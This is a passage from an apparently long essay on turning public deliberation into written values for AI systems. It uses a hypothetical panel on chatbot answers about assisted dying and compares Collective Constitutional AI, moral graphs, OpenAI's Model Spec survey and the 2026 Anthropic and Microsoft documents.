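The political theorist Chantal Mouffe would object to presenting consensus as the result of reason, as well as to the loss of views. In "Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?" (1999), she argued that deliberative theorists misunderstand political conflict, because some conflicts between values have no rational solution. In her view, every consensus reflects who had power when the parties reached it and leaves someone out, and calling it rational makes it harder to challenge. She thought democracy should instead help people see their opponents as adversaries with a right to fight for their position, not as enemies, and she called this agonistic pluralism.

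For the panel, this argument implies that any rule about assisted dying will be a victory for some values over others. A map that ends in a single recommendation may hide that, and Hannah would do better to remain an open opponent of the rule than to appear as a contributor to it.

Niemeyer and colleagues reply that deliberation does not have to aim at consensus. They state that the index "is not a measure of consensus" and that clarifying a disagreement can be as valuable as ending it. Enríquez and colleagues also argue that deliberation works by transforming disagreement rather than suppressing it.

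This answers the charge that deliberative theorists want everyone to agree on a conclusion. It answers Mouffe's point about power less well, because meta-consensus still requires agreement on which considerations are relevant. Niemeyer and colleagues say that the participants should settle this themselves as they deliberate, but a confident majority can influence that decision just as it can influence a vote. If the panel decided that religious objections were out of place in a discussion of software, the others might become very consistent with one another while Hannah could no longer object on religious grounds. Flechtner raises a similar concern about his own method. The index does not measure power, recognition or the forms of communication that Young defended, and if institutions made a good score compulsory, they might stop arguing about what deliberation is for.

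Mouffe's position also has a drawback. A patient who asks the chatbot for its view will get some kind of reply, so the company has to choose a rule even if the conflict never ends. It can still avoid presenting the rule as everyone's view, and can publish who lost the argument and why.

### Keeping disagreement on the map

The simplest protection is to link each entry to the words behind it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) includes a prompt for doing this with recommendations. The model searches a transcript for remarks that bear on a recommendation and returns each one with its identification number, the key phrases highlighted and a short explanation. Its instructions are to look for people's life experiences and for how the recommendation would affect them or their families. This would suit Gareth's story, because the map could link to it without breaking it up.

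Links let readers check what is on the map, but they don't reveal views that were left out. Organisers can test for omissions by writing, say, 20 unusual objections, mixing them with the real comments before the program runs, counting how many reach the map and then removing them. Twenty would be enough to detect a program that lost half of them, but not to distinguish a program that kept 80% from one that kept 90%. Publishing a list of the comments that the program left off the map would also help, because people could look for their own.

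People should approve any merging of their entries. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* warns that a system loses legitimacy when people can't contest how it represents them. Before merging Piotr's and Hannah's entries under the label "AI systems should not influence decisions about dying", a program should ask them both about a case that could separate their views, such as "Would you still object if hundreds of small organisations each ran their own system?" If their answers differ, it should keep two entries. Asking only whether the label covers their views could miss the difference, because both might say yes. Someone has to think of the case, which language models can probably help with, and the organisers could ask such questions only about merges that affect the decision.

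An author's approval also doesn't show that anyone else has understood the point. Scudder's *Listening Quality Index* (2022) treats the speaker's feeling heard as the last of several steps. Before that, the listener has to say that they listened, let the speaker finish, remember what the speaker said, respond, and respond to the substance. A listener who fails one step gets no credit for later ones. By this standard, Hannah's satisfaction with her box on the map would earn Piotr no credit if he could not recall what was in it.

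Dissent also needs its own place in the result. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) describes a method in which AI agents must end every session with a chosen option, the remaining objections, a minority report, and the conditions for reopening the question. A human group could use the same format. Hannah's objection would stay on the map as a separate item, linked to the rule it opposes. Piotr's would include the condition that the company should reconsider if many independent systems come into use. Hannah's might have no condition, and the map would make that difference clear.

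A minority report may become a place to put objections so that the majority can stop thinking about them. Naming a condition for reopening the question reduces this risk only if someone is responsible for checking whether the condition has been met. Too many separate entries would also make a large map unreadable. The organisers could show a simplified map first and let readers open each box to see the distinctions inside it, provided the simplified map marks which boxes contain a dispute.

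Finally, a process can report that the participants did not agree. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a system for policymakers that treats this as a proper result. It works in three main stages:

1. A language model proposes a set of stakeholders affected by a policy and gives each a background and a value system. Users can also choose these themselves.
2. AI agents playing the stakeholders debate. They state their proposals in Toulmin's form, and each objection has to quote the argument it attacks. The program builds an argument graph and uses Dung's rules to work out which proposals survive.
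3. The program reports on each proposal from the standpoint of several value systems or indicators, whether or not the agents agreed.

Requiring objections to quote their target is a good safeguard because it stops an agent from attacking a claim that nobody made. The system also treats an agent's failure to answer an objection as a concession, which would be risky in a human group. People leave objections unanswered because they are tired, upset or outnumbered, and a map that treated Hannah's silence as a concession would remove her position even though nobody had refuted it.

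Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give no figures on how well KITA AI works, and they warn that its results are not consultations with the population. They add that later stages can't recover a stakeholder missing from the first. The agents also inherit the biases of the models they run on. Flechtner's results suggest that even agents with different profiles may not handle their differences as people would. KITA AI is therefore most useful here as a model for reporting results from real participants.

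Reporting non-agreement works better if people expect it. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists questions for judging a deliberation, including whether the process foresees disagreement and whether participants accept it as a legitimate outcome. If the chair tells the panel at the start that it may finish divided, Hannah has less reason to give in at the end of a long day. Knowing this could also tempt a group to stop too soon. The chair can guard against that by accepting "we disagree" only when the members can say what they disagree about, in terms each side recognises as fair.

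## From a group's deliberation to written values for an AI system

If the assisted dying panel finishes divided, the company that consulted it still has to decide how its chatbot should reply to patients. Getting from a public's views to a model's behaviour takes six steps: choosing whom to ask, framing the question, collecting the views, turning them into written principles, training a model on those principles and testing the result. An issue map would mainly change how views are turned into principles, but its value depends on the other five steps.

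### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained a language model on principles that members of the American public had written and voted for. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) believe it was the first model of its kind. The model is now several generations out of date, but their paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*, is still useful because it describes the choices they made in turning the votes into the finished text.

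A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region, though its tools could not match by race. The researchers left out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants learned that AI researchers would use their rules to train a chatbot. To show what a usable rule looked like, the researchers supplied 21 examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. In pilots without examples, people were often confused and proposed things the project could not use.

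Participants voted in Polis, which the researchers had modified so that people had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because rewording a constitution would not give a chatbot any way to report a crime.

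The researchers then ranked the statements with Polis's measure of common ground, which multiplies the levels of agreement in the different opinion groups, in this case two. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and worked down the ranking until they had 95 ideas from the public. They wanted the two texts to be similar so that the training would be less likely to go wrong, but this meant that the company's document determined how many ideas the public's would contain.

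The cut-off score was 0.723. A statement that 85% of each group supported would have just missed it (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225), so the public's constitution contains only principles that most people in both groups accepted. If the groups were divided over whether a chatbot should give its own view on assisted dying, neither that statement nor its opposite would be included, and the constitution would give no guidance on the question.

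*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is less true of a minority that forms its own opinion group, because it can block a statement. But the criticism is fair when a minority is spread across both groups. If one person in ten in each group objected to a statement as firmly as Hannah objects to machines advising on death, the statement would still score 0.81 and become a principle.

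Next, three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. Merging kept an idea from gaining extra weight just because several people had submitted it. For example, they combined a statement about "thoughtful and truthful answers" with one about helping "in an honest manner". Ruth might object to this merger, since a chatbot can give truthful answers while dishonestly hiding which way it leans.

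Finally, the researchers reworded each principle as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, needs principles in this form. A language model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and developers use many such choices to train the final model. Such an instruction leaves out the reasons for it, its exceptions and the number of people who disagreed.

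### How the public's model behaved

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half of the ideas appeared in both texts. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, clarity and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

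On most tests, the two models performed about equally well:

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harm rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The two ratings come from people who chose between the models' answers. It is unclear which model did better on harm, because the score is "harmfulness" in the paper's table but "harmlessness" in its text. The difference is small either way, since a gap of 22 points on the usual scale for such ratings means one model would win about 53% of comparisons.

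The models differed most clearly in social bias. The test consists of questions that the given information cannot answer, and it measures whether the model relies on a stereotype instead. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability, perhaps because of the principles about accessibility. However, the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

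The models also responded differently to controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined to answer political survey questions more often than the other model did. Both behaviors are consistent with a constitution that emphasizes objectivity.

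Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests directly measures whether a model follows its constitution. They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. If a patient asked the model for its view on assisted dying, a principle about honesty might favour answering and one about impartiality might favour declining. The constitution would contain both principles but no rule for which should prevail, which is what the panel disagrees about.

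### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) point out that Collective Constitutional AI elicited statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". They doubt that everyone who agrees with one of these statements has the same value in mind.

Their alternative is a moral graph, which links values by judgements about which is wiser in a given situation. Applied to assisted dying, the method would work like this:

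1. **Interview.** A chatbot describes a situation, such as a terminally ill user asking what the system would do. It asks what a good reply should take into account, and what the participant paid attention to when making a similar choice in their own life.
2. **Write a card.** The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. It leaves out anything that is only a means to an end. When people choose a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, for example, they need it to be open, but what they value is a place where they can talk intimately.
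3. **Compare.** Participants see pairs of cards and judge which is wiser for the situation. One value is wiser than another if a person who had learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second. The first might clarify what mattered about the second, or balance it with something else.
4. **Link.** The program combines these judgements into a graph, in which each link runs from one value to a wiser one and applies only to that situation.

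The cards can separate different meanings of the same word. In one illustration, "honesty" becomes three values: matching claims to the evidence, making sure the listener understands, and speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Ruth and Piotr both appeal to autonomy but mean different things by it, so they would probably get separate cards.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about advice on abortion. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if other participants did not judge their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top of the graph, although nobody had picked them as experts. The results are encouraging, but they do not show how a model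 trained on the graph would behave, because the researchers left training to future work.

The method suits some disagreements less well because its graph can omit a claim about what nobody should do. Hannah believes that no machine should ever advise anyone about ending a life. The interviewer would ask about one of her own choices and might produce a card about staying with someone who is afraid. Hannah might like the card, but it would not contain her objection. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the interview to get past slogans to something more personal, which probably does make opponents easier to understand. An issue map would keep Hannah's claim, but it has no link for showing that one value improves on another.

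### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on a survey of around 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of whom lived in the United States.

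OpenAI compared people's judgments with its Model Spec without asking them to read it. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

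The 80% match does not necessarily show that people agreed with the Model Spec. The model that did the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences, which may partly explain why it matched participants. OpenAI acknowledges this and adds that the Model Spec is open to interpretation.

The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the system to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the first method had missed. A rule about assisted dying would also need to consider what users leave unsaid.

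OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The researchers did not check the final proposals with participants. They focused on widely shared preferences and left disagreements among participants to future research. But they collected participants' reasons and published the data, so others could now use those reasons to map the disagreements.

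*Chain of Alignment* (2024) aims to combine the public's wishes with expert knowledge, which would address one of OpenAI's concerns. Its participants judged one conversation at a time and had little reason to think about effects across millions of conversations, such as large-scale political manipulation.

### The public's part in the documents of 2026

Anthropic published a new 84-page constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, it tries to instil values by discussing the reasons for them with Claude. This is a large change from one-line principles, and it makes room for material that an issue map contains, such as the considerations on each side and the circumstances in which a rule should give way.

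The reasons in the new constitution come from Anthropic and the people it consulted. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list "several Claude models" among the authors and thank colleagues and external reviewers. *Claude new constitution*, a summary of the document, adds that Anthropic received advice from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Experts can supply good reasons, but choosing which experts to consult also means choosing whose reasons count.

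Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the company spent five to six months on it, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called it a constitution of sorts. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) summarises the main rules. Models must never resist correction or shutdown, must keep to the tasks people give them, and must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Users cannot override these limits.

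Microsoft opened the draft to public comment for six weeks and plans to use a revised version from 2027. Unlike the participants in Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public could respond to a complete text, which makes it easier to see how the rules fit together. But they commented after the company had settled on its central idea, that AI must always remain subordinate to people. They could object to that idea, but the whole document was already based on it.

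| Process | Who took part | What they did | Who settled the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Wrote statements and voted | Researchers, using the votes |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked answers and gave reasons | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Staff, outside experts and Claude models | Wrote, advised and reviewed | Anthropic |
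| Microsoft's draft code, September 2026 | Staff, then the public | Staff wrote a draft and the public commented | Microsoft |

The public had the most control over the wording in the earliest of the four, but that was a research project. The other three concern documents that companies use, or intend to use, for their products.

### From the assisted dying map to a draft rule

Collective Constitutional AI, the moral graph trial and OpenAI's survey did not use an issue map. The panel's map can show what such a map might add.

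Suppose Ruth, Piotr and Hannah compare the three positions in pairs, using the rankings they gave in the survey. Piotr and Hannah prefer "Lay out the main views" to "Give a view", and Ruth and Piotr prefer it to "Decline", so it wins both comparisons by two votes to one. The panel therefore adopts it, although only Piotr ranked it first.

In the format of Collective Constitutional AI, the result would be "Choose the response that best sets out the main views on assisted dying without recommending one". With the map, the facilitator can draft a fuller version by asking the panel whether each remaining argument supports the rule, limits it, or raises an objection to it that rewording would not resolve.

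| Part | Draft text | Source on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | If a user asks for the system's own view on assisted dying, it sets out the main views and recommends none. | The winning position |
| Reasons | The choice belongs to the patient. One system should not push millions of people the same way. | Piotr's arguments |
| Limit | The system explains that its developer has told it not to give a view. It does not claim to have none. | Ruth's argument from honesty, and the open issue of whether the system has views |
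| Limit | It answers factual questions directly, including questions about the law and treatment. | Gareth's comment about "a straight answer" |
| Limit | The company publishes the views that the system covers and explains how it chose them. | Hannah's objection that the choice of views also nudges people |
| Exception | If users seem to feel that they are a burden, the system responds to that first and helps them reach someone they can talk to. | Piotr's worry about vulnerable people |
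| Dissent | Ruth would let the system give a view. Hannah thinks no machine should advise anyone about ending a life. | The losing positions |
| Reopening | The company reconsiders if most people come to consult several independent systems, or if tests show that the summaries sway users as much as a stated view would. | Piotr's condition, and the prediction behind his argument |

Gareth should see the second limit before the company relies on it. If he meant that his mother was entitled to the system's opinion, the limit doesn't resolve his objection, and he should be listed with Ruth under "Dissent".

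The fuller version is also easier to test, because each limit and exception suggests a conversation to try on the trained model. A tester could ask, "But what do *you* think?", or write, "My daughter has given up her job to look after me". The second message also shows a weakness in the draft. Some people who write it will feel that they are a burden and others will be proud of their daughter, so the panel has to decide how readily the exception should apply. Its members would decide better after reading sample answers. Huang and colleagues think their participants would have benefited from seeing examples of how a model behaves.

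A panel could not do this for every principle. If each of the 95 ideas in the public's constitution had eight parts, the panel would have to discuss 760 entries. But most principles would not need it. Huang and colleagues measured how evenly people split on each statement, on a scale from 0 (everyone who voted was on the same side) to 1 (the two sides were equal). The median was 0.25, as when 85% agree, 10% disagree and 5% pass. A developer could adopt widely accepted statements by vote and send the ten most divisive to a panel for mapping. Collective Constitutional AI leaves out those divisive statements, so mapping them would add the most.

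### Who sets the question

A map can record challenges to the question at the top, but the developer decides which answers it will act on. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants could say how a chatbot should behave but not whether Anthropic should build it or how the company should be run. Huang and colleagues accept that their method does not cover such decisions and worry that it could distract from them. OpenAI chose the prompts in its survey and acknowledges that they shaped the responses.

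Hannah wants to know why people with a terminal illness are asking a chatbot instead of a person, and no rule about the chatbot's wording would answer that. A moderator following the 2023 criteria might therefore remove her question as irrelevant, as happened to the statement about reporting illegal activity. Removing that statement was reasonable for a list of training principles, but the statement still expressed a view about what an AI system should be able to do.

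The company could keep a second list, addressed to itself rather than to the model. Hannah's question would go on it, perhaps with a proposal that the company pay for a telephone line staffed by nurses. The company could also invite participants to propose and choose the main question before the panel meets, and publish the proposals it refuses to consider. It could still ignore the second list, but outsiders could see what it had ignored.

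### Who takes part

Twelve people cannot represent a chatbot's users, because a panel that small will often include nobody who holds an uncommon view. If one user in 20 holds a view, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 50 people who hold it. A sample that large could still miss some groups entirely, as Huang and colleagues' survey missed people unfamiliar with generative AI and OpenAI's missed people who could not read English.

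Maps and surveys need different samples. One person is enough to add a reason to a map, so a panel should include people likely to have different reasons, such as hospice patients, disabled people, doctors, carers and members of several religions. A larger representative sample can then vote on the reasons and the draft rule. In the moral graph trial, participants often judged the values of people with direct experience to be wise, which gives some support for seeking out such people.

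After combining the two, the company still has to decide how much each group should count. Suppose 70% of the public support the draft rule, but most of the terminally ill people on the panel want the system to give its view. The company could follow the majority or give more weight to those the rule affects most. People will disagree about this choice too because it depends on their values, so the company should make it before it knows the result.

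Public opinion and the law on assisted dying also differ from country to country. The moral graph ties each judgement to a situation, which could include where the user lives. OpenAI similarly raises the possibility of several sets of default behaviour. Different rules for different places would fit local views better, but a patient in a country that bans assisted dying might get less help from the system than a patient in a country that allows it.

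### Whether the reasons survive training

A developer can write good reasons into a constitution and still train a model whose behaviour doesn't reflect them. In early 2025, *C3AI* noted that researchers had not yet investigated how far a model trained with Constitutional AI follows any specific principle. It also cites Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles were enough to make a model relatively harmless, but that specific ones helped to control the finer details of its behaviour. Their finding is some reason to think detailed rules are worth writing.

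When Huang and colleagues showed the public's model a principle from its own constitution, it tended to respond favourably, while the other model tended to disagree. This suggests the training had some effect, but asking a model whether it agrees is not enough, because it can endorse a principle in one conversation and break it in the next.

Researchers could test whether reasons matter by training three models to follow the same rule, which is to lay out the main views on assisted dying without recommending one. The first model would also learn Piotr's reason, that one system should not push millions of people the same way. The second would learn a reason closer to Hannah's, that machines should not advise people about ending their lives. The third would learn only the rule.

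The researchers would then test the models on cases not mentioned in the rule. One case could be a user of a popular chatbot asking how to vote in a referendum on taxes, where only Piotr's reason would apply. Another could be a patient asking a small hospice's own system whether to stop dialysis, where Hannah's reason would apply and Piotr's would have little force. If all three models answered alike, the reasons would have made no difference in these cases, even if the models could recite them accurately.

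Reasons that survive could also have unintended effects. The second model might refuse to discuss stopping dialysis at all, though the panel never considered that question. The developer would have to look for such effects and take the surprising ones back to the panel. Anthropic's approach faces a similar risk, since a model that applies explanations flexibly has more room to apply them wrongly. According to *Claude new constitution*, Anthropic accepts that training a model to match the document remains difficult, and it commits to reporting gaps between the model and the document.

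The company must also decide whether to include the dissent in the training text. A model trained on Hannah's objection could explain it fairly to a user who asked, but it might also decline questions that the rule requires it to answer. It may be safer to train the model on the rule, reasons, limits and exception, and to keep the dissent and the conditions for reopening in a public record. The system could look up that record when someone asks why it won't give a view.

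### Whether the developer is bound

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all kept the final decision to themselves. OpenAI acknowledged this and said public proposals were less likely to succeed if they would change the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as evolving and says the company is investing in public feedback. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says it remains to be seen how far Anthropic will invite continuing scrutiny of its constitution and whether outsiders will have any real authority to change it.

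Companies have a case for keeping some control, because a panel might approve a rule that breaks the law in some countries or that people could misuse in ways the panel did not foresee. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that participants could not have seen from single conversations. But a company that can reject any proposal for any reason has only asked for advice, and it should not claim that the public chose the resulting rule.

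The panel's power could fall between advice and full control. Before the panel meets, the company could publish the only grounds on which it will reject a result, such as illegality or a specific danger to users. If it rejected the exception for people who feel they are a burden, it would have to add its reason to the map as an objection, under its own name. Piotr could reply, and the panel could vote again. A map suits this better than a list of principles because the company has to answer a particular argument, and everyone can see whether it has.

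The conditions for reopening need similar protection. A company that profits from a popular chatbot has little incentive to announce that the chatbot's summaries are swaying patients. The panel could have an outside body check the conditions, with a fixed date, a budget and access to the test results. If the body found that a condition had been met, the company would have to reconvene a panel within, say, three months.
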